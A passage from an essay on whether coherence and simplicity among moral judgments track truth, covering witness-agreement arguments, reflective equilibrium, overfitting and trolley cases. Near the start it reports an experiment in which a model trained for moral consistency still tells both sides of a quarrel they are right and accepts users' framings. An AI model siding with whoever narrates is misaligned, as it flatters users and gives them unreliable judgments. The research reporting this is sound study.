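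| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training made the model's verdicts depend less on the order of the options, but the model still told both parties to a quarrel that they were in the right. Its replies also became more direct and used "must" and "should" more often.

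Greater decisiveness could explain the drop in the first row without any better judgment. Suppose a model picks its favoured option with probability p each time, whatever the order. The chance that its two answers differ is

2p(1 − p)

A rate of 14.3% corresponds to a p of about 92%, and 6.6% to about 97%. A slightly more decisive model would therefore change its verdict half as often, even if it favoured the same option as before in every case, right or wrong. (Real models may also prefer whichever option comes first, which this calculation leaves out.)

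The training gave the model no comparable reason to stop siding with every narrator. The contradiction in doing so only appears when someone compares the model's answers to two accounts of the same quarrel. In the tournament, all eight competing answers responded to the same prompt, so the judge never made that comparison. The prompts also told the model to resolve the dilemma strictly within its assigned framework, so it had little to gain from questioning how the problem was posed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on whatever is available, and "the cheapest premise for a verdict is the one in the prompt". They haven't tested this explanation.

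Even the improvement in consistency across orderings was limited to some comparisons. When the model compared arguments written by people, changing their order changed its preference 38.5% of the time after training, up from 29.9% before.

The four worked examples greatly reduced how often the model sided with both narrators, so a small model can avoid this contradiction. But with those examples, the model accepted the user's framing far more often and called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. Each kind of consistency seems to need its own training or examples, and improving one can worsen another.

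The figures for framing are the least certain, because the model scored its own replies. When a larger model from the same family scored them, the share accepting the user's framing rose from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after. Both sets of scores show a rise, but they differ on how common acceptance is. The fall in accuracy on fables is better established, though finding the moral of a fable is partly a test of reading. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, but two variants showed the same split between order and the other measures.

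The experiment shows that a model can become more consistent in one respect without judging better. It doesn't show that training for coherence fails, because the training rewarded good arguments and didn't penalise verdicts that contradicted each other across cases.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would focus on the cases where a model disagrees with the people whose judgments it was trained on. Delphi disagreed with crowdworkers on about 7% of new situations. Some of those disagreements may have been corrections and many were surely mistakes, but an overall agreement score can't distinguish between them.

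Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same human verdicts. They would also penalize one copy for contradicting itself across rewordings, narrators and related cases, and give the other the same amount of extra training without the penalty. Ideally, they would leave one kind of contradiction out of the penalty, such as siding with both narrators, and see whether it declines anyway. The test should also include pairs of cases that deserve different verdicts, like killing a bear to save a child and killing one to please a child. Otherwise a model that condemned everything would get a perfect score for consistency.

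It is harder to decide which copy is right when they disagree. One standard is what people conclude after learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments on each side. They should reach their conclusions before seeing the models' answers, which could sway them. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-style problems shifted users' judgments.

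Suppose the coherent copy overrules 100 verdicts, and on reflection people give up 60 of them and stand by 40. That is a net gain of 20. But if a majority vote over each person's repeated answers would have corrected the same 60 mistakes and wrongly overruled only 10 verdicts, its net gain would have been 50, and the extra coherence would have done worse than a much simpler method.

People who share a prejudice may keep it even after reflection, so this standard would miss some of the errors that matter most. In a second experiment, researchers could invent cases whose verdicts follow a known rule, then add errors. Some errors should be random, and others should follow a consistent prejudice that conflicts with the rule's verdicts on related cases. The researchers could then count how many errors of each kind the penalty removes, and how many correct exceptions it also removes.

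## Is coherence among moral judgments evidence that they are true?

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified if it belongs to a set of beliefs that fit together (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). The classic argument for treating coherence as evidence of truth comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, and Olsson (2005) examines it in detail in *The Impossibility of Coherence*. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Nobody should believe any one of them alone, but their agreement would be a strange coincidence if the story were false. He thought this agreement could make the story "practically certain", and that the same reasoning applies to memories and the senses. For ethics, the argument would be that many people whose moral judgments are partly reliable would hardly agree unless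 they were responding to something real.

Suppose three witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and "yes" starts out with an even chance. If all three say yes, the probability that they are right is

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 77%

Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten independent witnesses who all said yes would raise the probability to 98%. But if the second and third witnesses copied the first, there is only one independent report, and the probability stays at 60%.

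Usually nobody knows whether the witnesses copied. Suppose there is an even chance that they all repeated one source. If three witnesses all say yes, the probability that the claim is true rises to 64%, but if ten all say yes, it rises to only 60%. Ten independent witnesses this unreliable would be unanimous less than 1% of the time, so their unanimity suggests that they copied, and agreement among more witnesses can therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among fewer.

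### Do one culture's verdicts qualify?

Lewis's argument needs two conditions, which Olsson states in terms of probability. The witnesses must be independent, so that, given whether the claim is true, one report doesn't change the probability of another. Each witness must also have some credibility, so that a single report raises the probability of what it reports. If three witnesses guess at random, their agreement leaves a 50% probability unchanged. If each is right only 40% of the time, their unanimous yes lowers it to 23%. Reports can easily cohere without meeting either condition. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel can be more coherent than reality.

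The moral verdicts of people in one culture are far from independent, because people who grew up with the same laws, schools and religion have partly copied from the same sources. Averaging their verdicts removes momentary errors, but it only gives a better estimate of the view they share, so thousands of these people may add little to the evidence of a few. Agreement between societies with little contact should count for more, though evolution may have given them all the same bias.

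Independence also fails if someone creates the agreement deliberately. A detective who presses three witnesses until their stories match can't offer the match as evidence. Reflective equilibrium changes judgments to make them cohere, and a search such as Internal Coherence Maximization does the same with labels, so the resulting coherence isn't the kind of coincidence Lewis's argument relies on. Coherence that nobody arranged would be better evidence. For example, a rule learned from some people's verdicts might predict the verdicts of people with a very different upbringing.

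The second condition is harder to check, because moral judgments can't be compared with a later outcome, such as a bankruptcy or an exam result, to see how often they are right. Even Lewis thought coherence could only increase credibility that was already there.

### Why no coherence score tracks truth

Even if both conditions hold, whether the more coherent of two sets of judgments is also the more probable depends on how coherence is measured. Imagine ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses both say that Steve did it, and two others both say that Steve, Martin or David did it. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, so both pairs get the top score of 1. Another, from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, divides the same probability by the product of the claims' separate probabilities. On this measure the first pair scores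 10 and the second 3.3, because agreement on a specific claim is more striking.

A third measure is the probability that all the claims are true. Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the logarithm of this probability. Olsson rejects the measure because it ignores agreement. Two witnesses who both name Steve get the same score as one who says "Steve, Martin or David" and another who says "Steve, John or James", since both witnesses in either pair can be right only if Steve did it. Maximising this probability means finding the set of answers that was most plausible as a whole beforehand, which is a sensible aim but not Lewis's. Philosophers are still proposing new measures, such as the one in Hartmann and Trpin's *A New Posterior Probability-Based Measure of Coherence* (2024).

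No improved measure of coherence can do everything coherentists wanted. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) prove this by comparing two sets of three claims, each reported by independent and equally reliable sources. Before any source reports, the probabilities are as follows.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
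| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Once all three reports are in, the probability that a whole set is true is

P = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

where aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i claims are false, and x is the chance that a source reports a claim when it is false divided by the chance that it does so when the claim is true. (In the earlier witness example x is ⅔, a₀ and a₃ are both ½, and the formula gives the same 77%.)

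With good sources, where x is 0.1, the second set is more probable, at 65% against 61%, but with poorer ones, where x is 0.5, the first set is more probable, at 17% against 15%. Good sources are very unlikely to make two mistakes together, so the risk of a single error matters most, and it is lower in the second set. Poorer sources make double errors more often, which makes the second set less probable because it had a 70% chance of containing two falsehoods. So whichever set we call more coherent will be less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

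Olsson reaches a similar result for witnesses who agree completely. Each of his two witnesses either always tells the truth or guesses, and nobody knows which. If their story has a prior probability of h, and each witness has a probability r of being truthful, then after both tell it its probability is

P = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If r is 10%, the witnesses' agreement raises the probability of a story that starts at 50% to 60%, and that of a story that starts at 10% to 33%. If r is 50%, the probabilities rise to 90% and 93%, so the story that started out less likely becomes the more probable one, because two guessers would rarely choose the same improbable story. A measure of coherence depends only on what the witnesses say, so it must rank these two stories the same way whatever r is. Olsson proves that no coherence measure that distinguishes between any such cases can always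 give the higher score to the more probable story.

Agreement can still be evidence under both theorems. In all these examples the reports raised the probability of what they reported, in Bovens and Hartmann's case from 5% to at least 15%. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is to assume that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. A set of symptoms that all point to one disease is clearly more coherent than a set of symptoms that rarely occur together, but some other pairs of sets may have no ranking. Using a program to select the set of moral judgments with the highest coherence score means assuming that every pair can be ranked. Concluding that the selected set is more likely to be true requires a further reason, such as knowledge of how reliable the judgments were to begin with.

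Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a simpler objection in 1994. In their example, quoted in Merricks's *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away. She then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the belief that he has a twin makes her beliefs more coherent, but it lowers the probability that all of them are true, because a larger set of beliefs has more ways to contain a mistake.

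Merricks replies that what matters is whether each belief is likely to be true. Discovering the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more probable and makes none of the detective's earlier beliefs less probable. Someone who wanted only to avoid having a single false belief should believe almost nothing. Olsson replies that Klein and Warfield treat the twin's existence as a proposition without evidence, but the detective has evidence for it. Suppose she was 70% sure of Dunnit's guilt, and the new evidence makes the twin 90% likely and guilt 95% likely if the twin exists. The probability that Dunnit is guilty and has a twin is then about 86%, which is higher than the probability of guilt alone before she found the evidence.

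Merricks's standard seems the right one for moral correction, because people act on verdicts one at a time. By that standard, the most probable complete outlook isn't always the best choice, as in the earlier trolley example with three outlooks.

### Tidying up prejudice

In ethics, the main dispute is about credibility. Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium may be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (reported in Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He argued that someone's confidence in a moral belief shows how strongly she holds it, but that nobody had given a reason to think it also shows how credible the belief is. R. M. Hare dismissed the method as argument from received opinion and hoped to derive ethics from logic and the facts, without relying on moral intuitions.

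Rawls's filters for considered judgments are one answer to Brandt, but they can let prejudices through. Someone can calmly hold a prejudice absorbed in childhood and have no personal stake in it. Filtering by confidence can even make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium describes a person with far-right commitments who also feels a faint pull towards equality. Discarding her hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to improve her view.

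Wide equilibrium is a better answer, because it lets people ask where their judgments came from. In *Scepticism about Intuition*, Lenman (2015) imagines that he feels uneasy on hearing that a friend's brother often gives to charity, and then learns that psychologists had hypnotised him to feel disgust at the word "often". He would drop the judgment, and in doing so he would be using wide equilibrium, which tests judgments against everything else a person knows. Lenman also doubts that critics such as Peter Singer can do without moral intuitions. Singer wants to discard some of them as products of evolution, yet he relies on the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit a judgment by itself, because evolution probably also helps to explain people's most admirable traits.

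This defence works only if the background theories have support of their own. Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide equilibrium, therefore required that they not rest on the same moral judgments as the principles they are meant to support. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who thinks that nobody should be very badly off. To support that view, she adopts the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices, and then cites the theory as further evidence. In Lewis's terms, her second witness has copied the first. By contrast, medical records showing that patients with foreign surnames do as well after a transplant as anyone else would be independent evidence against a judge who gives such patients lower priority.

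*Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, by Trpin and Justin, uses simulations to study people who protect the coherence of their beliefs without such checks. Simulated investigators had to learn how strongly clouds, rain and a lawn sprinkler affect one another and whether the grass is wet. Some accepted all the data, while others rejected any batch that made their beliefs less coherent. When 30% of the observations were wrong at random, the selective investigators ended up closer to the truth than the others after 50 rounds, especially if they had started out close to it. When the errors came from a source with a consistent bias, being selective didn't help and usually did slight harm. In some runs, the selective investigators moved away from the truth while the others moved towards it.

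Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit of coherence to conservatism, since investigators who reject most updates keep what they started with. Coherence therefore helped most where the starting beliefs were already fairly credible, and Brandt doubts that moral beliefs are. The simulations concern facts about the weather, but the problem of consistent bias doesn't depend on the subject.

### The coherent villain

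Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reaching reflective equilibrium isn't enough for justification. The encyclopedia gives their example of someone whose considered judgments include the view that killing at random is morally required. She may be calm, informed and confident, and have nothing to gain. If she brings her principles into line with this view, she meets the method's requirements, yet she doesn't seem justified. Kelly and McGrath would allow into the process only judgments that the person is already justified in holding. If that restriction is what excludes her, then justification depends mainly on the quality of the starting judgments and less on their coherence.

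Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. If his only principle is that he should do so, and all his verdicts follow from it, he gets the maximum score of 1 in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. He starts in full equilibrium, so his views need no adjustment. His outlook is also very simple, though simplicity is a separate virtue from coherence.

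Defenders of the method can reply that real villains rarely have such coherent views. Many rely on false beliefs about their victims, which wide equilibrium would expose, or make exceptions for themselves that they wouldn't accept from anyone else. But slavery had intelligent defenders with fairly coherent systems, and the reply doesn't apply to Caligula, who has no false beliefs to correct.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who defends coherentism in ethics, distinguishes being justified from being right. People can assess a moral belief only by their other beliefs, so someone with terrible starting points may be justified in believing a terrible conclusion, just as a careful scientist with misleading data may be justified in believing a false theory. This is a reasonable account of when to blame people for their beliefs, but in giving it he concedes that the coherence of a person's beliefs may be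 no sign that they are true.

Beisbart and Brun require some of the judgments in the final equilibrium to have credibility that doesn't come from coherence, so on their account Caligula may be coherent without being justified. Someone still has to decide whose judgments have that credibility. Beisbart and Brun think it plausible that normal people can tell reasonably well, and add that everyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume something similar. That seems fair, but Caligula could make the same assumption about himself. In their view, equilibrium provides the kind of justification that goes with understanding a subject, for which truth is only one aim among several, and they don't claim that it is mainly a guide to truth.

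Constructivists can avoid having to show that coherence is evidence of moral truth. If coherence is part of the procedure that determines which moral judgments are correct, it helps make them correct, and there is no separate fact for it to be evidence of. They then don't need to show that people's judgments are independent sources of evidence about such a fact.

The consequences of constructivism depend on what its procedure requires besides coherence. If it requires only coherence with a person's own values, then Caligula's cruelty is correct for Caligula, and some constructivists accept this. Others, following Kant, argue that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people, so Caligula must have made a mistake in reasoning and was never fully coherent. If that argument fails, the procedure needs some additional moral content to exclude him. People can also reach different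 equilibria, as in Freivogel's simulations, so a constructivist would need some other way to choose between them or would have to accept more than one moral truth.

Constructivism doesn't automatically support a learned model either. On this view, moral truth is determined by a procedure that people carry out, or would endorse if they did. Fitting a compact rule to their pooled judgments may not be such a procedure.

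### Something has to go, but what?

A contradiction between moral judgments is stronger evidence of error than coherence is of truth. Regardless of how people were brought up, a contradiction means at least one of the judgments is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

Suppose the kidney volunteer is 90% confident that it was wrong to pass over one patient, 80% confident that it was fine to pass over another, and 70% confident that nothing morally relevant separates the two cases. She then notices that these three beliefs can't all be true. If she had treated them as independent until then, ruling out that combination lowers her confidence to about 80%, 60% and 40%. Giving up any one of the three would restore consistency equally well, but she has most reason to give up the third because she is least confident in it. She would then keep both verdicts and look for a morally relevant difference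 between the patients.

Now suppose she realises that the first patient reminded her of her brother, and that she should have been only 50% confident in that verdict before considering the conflict. The three figures become about 31%, 72% and 58%, so she should give up the first verdict. The contradiction is the same in both versions, and which belief she should give up depends on how credible each one was on its own.

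A model can keep both verdicts only if its data record some difference between the patients.

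## Is a simpler moral theory more likely to be true?

A moral theory can be coherent and still consist of a long list of special clauses. Philosophers usually want something shorter, and many will accept a shorter theory even if it contradicts more of their moral judgments. The economist Robin Hanson (2002) gives a statistical reason for this preference in *Why Health Is Not Special*. He argues that the more error people expect in their moral intuitions, the simpler the principles they should accept.

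Hanson compares reflective equilibrium to drawing a curve through data points. The points are intuitions about particular cases, the curve is a set of principles, and the gap between a point and the curve is the error in that intuition if the principles are true. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point, while a very simple one misses many of them, so more intuitions have to be counted as mistakes. Hanson scores each set of principles by multiplying its prior plausibility by the probability of getting those intuitions if it were true. Choosing the set with the highest score amounts to choosing the shortest description of the intuitions.

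Suppose that waiting for a kidney earns a patient priority only after three years, at two points for each further year. For patients who have waited one to five years, the correct scores are then 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4. The closest straight line gives −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2. Suppose also that a judge's five scores happen to be exactly right, though nobody knows it. If her errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, her scores are more probable under the bent rule than under the straight one by a factor of

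e^(D / 2σ²)

where D is the sum of the squared gaps between her scores and the line, here 2.8. Someone who expects errors of about half a point gets a factor of 270, and someone who expects errors of about two points gets 1.4. If both of them began by thinking the straight rule ten times as plausible, the first should now accept the bent rule and the second should keep the straight one. Hanson uses this kind of reasoning to explain how people with similar intuitions can reach different equilibria.

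### Missing the bend or following the noise

A real judge's scores would contain errors, and a rule fitted to them can go wrong in two ways. Its shape may be too simple to follow the truth, which statisticians call bias, or it may shift with the accidents of one particular set of scores, which they call variance. On average,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

The table shows the expected errors of three rules for scoring the five patients, at three levels of noise. A flat rule gives everyone the same score, a straight line has a height and a slope, and a free rule gives each waiting time its own score. Each number estimated from the judge's scores adds σ²/5 to the variance, so the expected error is 2.56 + σ²/5 for the flat rule, 0.56 + 2σ²/5 for the straight line, and σ² for the free rule.

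| Typical error in a score | Flat rule | Straight line | Free rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.61 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 2 points | 3.36 | 2.16 | 4.00 |
| 4 points | 5.76 | 6.96 | 16.00 |

The free rule does best when there is little noise, because it can follow the bend. The straight line does better with more noise, and the flat rule, which ignores waiting time, does best with the most noise. This supports Hanson's advice. But waiting time matters just as much in the last row as in the first, so the flat rule does best there even though it is false.

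The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober made the link between simplicity and overfitting well known in 1994. Their paper's title names the benefit as "more accurate predictions", which a false theory can make. Simplicity used this way protects against noise, and people need less of it as they collect more data. If 100 judges scored each patient independently, the free rule would be more accurate than the line even if each judge's scores had errors of four points, at 0.16 against 0.62.

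If every judge gave half a point too much for each year of waiting, neither simplicity nor extra judges would help, because the straight line and the free rule would both reproduce the mistake. Hanson suggests two signs of such shared errors. One is that an intuition has an accidental origin, as it would if experimenters had implanted it at random. The other is that it secretly favours the person who has it, or their group, like a slaveholder's sincere belief that slaves couldn't cope with freedom. He thinks common intuitions about health care show both signs, because humans evolved to care for the sick partly to prove their loyalty to allies. He therefore recommends finding principles that fit our intuitions on other subjects and applying them to health care. Someone who distrusts enough of their intuitions might end up with a very general principle such as utilitarianism.

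This advice depends on distrusting the right judgments. Suppose someone ignores the judge's scores for the patients who waited four and five years. The other three scores are all zero, so the simplest rule that fits them is that waiting never matters. That rule is wrong about the patients whose scores were ignored. If health care raises considerations that other subjects don't, Hanson's method would miss them in the same way.

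### Overfitting in philosophy

Philosophers often abandon a theory because of one convincing counterexample. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) calls this method "error-fragile" (a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg) because one wrong verdict can make everyone discard a correct theory for good. Suppose a field has 50 standard thought experiments, and the accepted verdict on each has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is about 8%, so a theory that agrees with all of them is very probably wrong somewhere.

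Williamson doubts that more care would help, because philosophers have studied the standard cases for decades, and the mistakes that remain may come from rules of thumb that all humans share. He recommends that philosophers follow scientists in preferring theories with few degrees of freedom, meaning few parts that can vary independently. A polynomial with five adjustable numbers can pass through any five points. The one through the five correct kidney scores gives 0 to a patient who has waited six years and −20 to one who has waited seven, when the correct scores are 6 and 8. A straight line fitted to the same five scores comes closer, giving 4.2 and 5.2.

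A less flexible theory also can't fit every verdict, so a mistaken verdict may stand out, but only if most of the verdicts used to build the theory don't share the mistake.

Williamson's main example of overfitting is the attempt to define knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Philosophers then added clause after clause, and each new definition met new counterexamples. Williamson rejects the view that the original definition was right and the counterexamples were noise. He asks anyone who holds it to identify the rule of thumb that misleads people, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict in question. They would also have to explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief when people don't use it that way. Similar demands seem fair for anyone who dismisses a moral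 intuition as noise.

Williamson also does not treat every addition to a theory as a fault. The study of meaning advanced greatly when Saul Kripke added a parameter for possible worlds to the logic of necessity.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the worry to ethics. The paper distinguishes moral laws, which help make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which only predict whether acts are right or wrong and can be useful even if partly false. Ethicists tend to patch a model whenever it gives an answer they dislike, and they have many cases to test it on. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 under the trolley problem alone. Powers argues that a model patched this way acquires arbitrary parts and can fit almost anything, so it predicts badly and doesn't help us detect mistaken verdicts.

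Powers illustrates this with Kant, who held that we must always treat humanity as an end, whether in men or women, but also accepted that husbands were superior to wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but describes the claim about husbands as a patch that makes the theory match the opinions of people around Kant. Under the patched theory, women's lower incomes and unequal place in public life are also acceptable.

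Kant's clause is a clear moral error but an odd example of overfitting. A statistician detects overfitting when a model predicts new data badly, but the patched theory would probably have predicted further verdicts of Kant's contemporaries very well. A compact model of those verdicts would have kept the clause, like the earlier one about foreign surnames. The patched theory predicts badly only when compared with the moral facts, which nobody can use as a test set.

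Powers would use simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are otherwise equal, because nobody knows how much explanatory power or coverage is worth giving up for it. Scientists' other checks don't carry over well to ethics either. Ethicists may have too few good verdicts to hold some back for testing, and agreement among moral models proves little when people want to resolve the disagreements.

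Powers mainly advises giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "harm one to save many" generates both the trolley and footbridge cases. It doesn't obviously generate Kamm's Tractor Case, where a tractor is also heading for the five people, and the diverted trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that if a model gives a bad answer to the Tractor Case, the mistake may have been asking the model about that case.

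This is good advice if verdicts on strange cases are noisier. That is plausible, but Powers doesn't try to show it, and accepts that some strange cases may turn out to be very important. A moral law would still have to cover every strange case.

### One principle or several?

Douglas Portmore denies that simplicity is a virtue in a moral theory. In *Kantsequentialism* (2025), a book manuscript that combines Kantian and utilitarian ideas, he gives everyone four obligatory ends: showing respect for persons, promoting the overall good, being partial to people with whom they have special relationships, and not risking disaster. Dropping one of these ends would make the theory simpler, but Portmore wouldn't count that in its favour. In the first chapter, he recognises only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. Unifying power may account for some of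 what others value in simplicity, since a principle that explains many verdicts can replace several that each explain a few.

Portmore warns against underfitting as well as overfitting, and holds that people may believe things are as they seem until they have grounds for doubt. Hanson's signs of error could presumably be such grounds. Portmore and Hanson probably differ over how much error to expect in an intuition that shows none of these signs.

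W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, returning kindness and not injuring people, and that no deeper principle unites them. He thought that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". He also thought these duties were self-evident to any sufficiently mature person who considers them carefully. Someone that confident expects little noise, so the first row of the table applies, where the most flexible rule does best.

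But knowing that promises and kindness both matter doesn't settle how much each counts when they conflict. A learner has to estimate those weights from verdicts, and each added weight is another estimate that noise in the verdicts can distort. With few verdicts, a model that recognised fewer duties might judge new cases better even if Ross were right about morality.

Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that simplicity can be a sign of truth as well as a protection against noise. Suppose ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If each kind falls under a separate duty or none, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong, and only one matches the facts. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, settles every case, and there are 20 candidate features, there are only 20 possible patterns. If the possibilities within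 each view are equally likely, the facts are about 51 times as probable on the single-feature view. We reason the same way when we conclude that two students who handed in identical essays worked together.

The weak point is the assumption that the pluralist, who believes in separate duties, had no idea beforehand which duties exist. If she had given each of the ten an independent 90% chance, the probability of all ten would have been 35%, against 5% on the single-feature view, and the evidence would favour pluralism by seven to one. A defender of the single-feature view can object that her confidence comes from the same intuitions that were supposed to be the evidence. Ross would deny this, because he thought people could see that these duties hold without further evidence, as they can with a mathematical axiom.

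How far people should revise their intuitions also depends on how plausible they already found simple theories and how reliable they think their intuitions are, and Zhao doesn't claim that the argument settles the matter. Ross trusted his intuitions and stayed close to common sense, whereas Michael Huemer, a realist who suspects that many intuitions come from bias or framing, is willing to reject many of them.

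### Simplicity without moral facts

Zhao's argument is about which moral theory is more likely to be true, so it works only if there are moral truths. Zhao uses "realism" broadly enough to include views on which those truths depend on human minds, so some constructivists can use the argument too. Williamson can also use it, since he defends a "realist" account of value in a 2025 book, as Clarke-Doane reports in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). Quasi-realists will find it harder to use, because it requires degrees of confidence in one moral claim given another, and Zhao doubts that attitudes such as disapproval can serve as degrees of confidence.

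Other anti-realists need a different reason to overrule intuitions for the sake of a simple theory, and Zhao rejects three candidates. One is that simple theories are easier to use. But people make most moral judgments without effort, while working out which act would produce the most happiness can take an enormous amount of calculation.

Another argument comes from Shelly Kagan, who rejects any moral distinction that can't be explained by a more general one. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions. That match hardly justifies the principle. Kagan's ban can be read as a moral claim that relying on an unexplained distinction treats people unfairly. Zhao replies that most people accept the distinction between friends and strangers without wanting a deeper explanation, and that even Kagan's explanations have to stop somewhere.

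The last candidate is personal taste. Jonathan Bennett wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao thinks it would be wrongly self-assertive to condemn other people based on a taste they don't share. Zhao concludes that there may be no justification for large revisions if realism is false, though anti-realists can still repair inconsistencies that become a nuisance.

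Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who leans towards anti-realism, asks why someone with no moral facts to discover should try to fit simple principles to her intuitions at all. She could follow her gut in every case, which would fit her intuitions perfectly. He is unsatisfied by the answer that some people happen to like consistency. Her liking for consistency is irrelevant when two commitments contradict each other, because nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it. If the commitments are compatible but fit together awkwardly, a preference for tidiness seems too weak to outweigh suffering and death.

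Carlsmith's own answer, in a second essay, is that systematising lets people take responsibility for what they are doing. It shows them which policies are possible and what their actual policy amounts to. A man who declares that all men are equal while owning slaves can learn from the contradiction that he isn't the person he claimed to be.

Carlsmith also imagines someone who is horrified by a dog suffering in a cramped crate but feels nothing for a pig in the same position. She looks for the curve that best fits her reactions and finds that she responds to whichever animals her culture values. She can then look at the pig again and decide to care about it.

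In that example, the fitted curve is accurate, and the correction comes from her decision. A compact model of her verdicts could have shown her the curve, but if the model also used it to judge new cases, it would go on ignoring pigs. Carlsmith's answer gives a reason to want principles that a person can understand. He warns against distorting or simplifying oneself to get them, so he isn't asking for the large revisions that Zhao doubts an anti-realist can justify.

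### Short in which language?

How simple a rule looks depends on the concepts available to state it. Suppose the kidney records list "years waited beyond three" instead of total years. The bent rule is then two points per listed year, with one number to estimate. A learner given this as the right feature has no bias and a variance of σ²/5, so its expected errors at the three noise levels are 0.05, 0.8 and 3.2. Being given the right concept lets it beat every rule in the table at every noise level.

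Counting a model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, doesn't solve this problem. Williamson points out that a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so someone can always rewrite a model with many parameters as a model with one. A wave with three parameters can fit all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough, yet scientists would usually prefer a cubic curve with four. He therefore treats the count as a useful rule of thumb, and thinks researchers learn from experience in their own field how much flexibility is too much. Ethicists have less of that experience because they can rarely check a prediction.

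Whatever the data, the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. With enough data this difference stops mattering, but it can matter a great deal before then. Suppose one learner already has the concept of consent and can refer to it in 5 bits, while another needs 200 bits to spell it out. If a rule about consent saves a tenth of a bit per verdict, it saves 100 bits over 1,000 verdicts. The first learner should then adopt the rule, but the second should not until it has more than 2,000 verdicts.

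A neural network's architecture and earlier training largely determine which concepts it can easily use. A language model has read millions of discussions of promises, consent and fairness, so rules that use these concepts should be easy for it to learn. It has also read a lot of text that sorts people by sex and nationality, which makes a clause about husbands or foreign surnames just as easy to learn. A network that had seen only tables of ages and waiting times would have to learn all these concepts from scratch.

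Even utilitarianism seems short partly because "well-being" is a single word. Specifying what makes a life go well for every kind of creature would take a much longer statement. Two learners with different basic concepts could therefore receive the same verdicts, prefer short theories equally strongly, and still arrive at different moralities.

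## Would a learner seeking coherence erase the difference between the trolley and footbridge cases?

Most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but far fewer would push a man in front of it to save the same five. Both acts kill one person and save five, so a rule that only counts lives treats them alike. That rule is very short, but whether a learner that prefers short rules would adopt it depends on how many verdicts the learner has and how many bits it takes to state the difference between the cases.

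### Three ways to stop a trolley

The original trolley case comes from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A runaway tram is heading for five workmen, and its driver can only steer it onto another track, where there is one. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one, and asked why a judge may not frame an innocent man to save five hostages.

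*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaces the driver with a bystander, which gives the switch case. In Thomson's loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, who survive only because the workman's body stops the trolley. She thought the bystander may turn the trolley in both cases but may not push the man in the footbridge case.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented all three cases to 70,000 website visitors. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. In every country, people chose the sacrifice most often in the switch case and least often in the footbridge case.

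The percentages are less dependable. About 20,000 visitors filled in a survey, three quarters of them men and three quarters under 32. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports lower figures from a sample of younger and older adults, 65% of whom judged it appropriate to turn the trolley and 27% to push the man.

### What produces the gap

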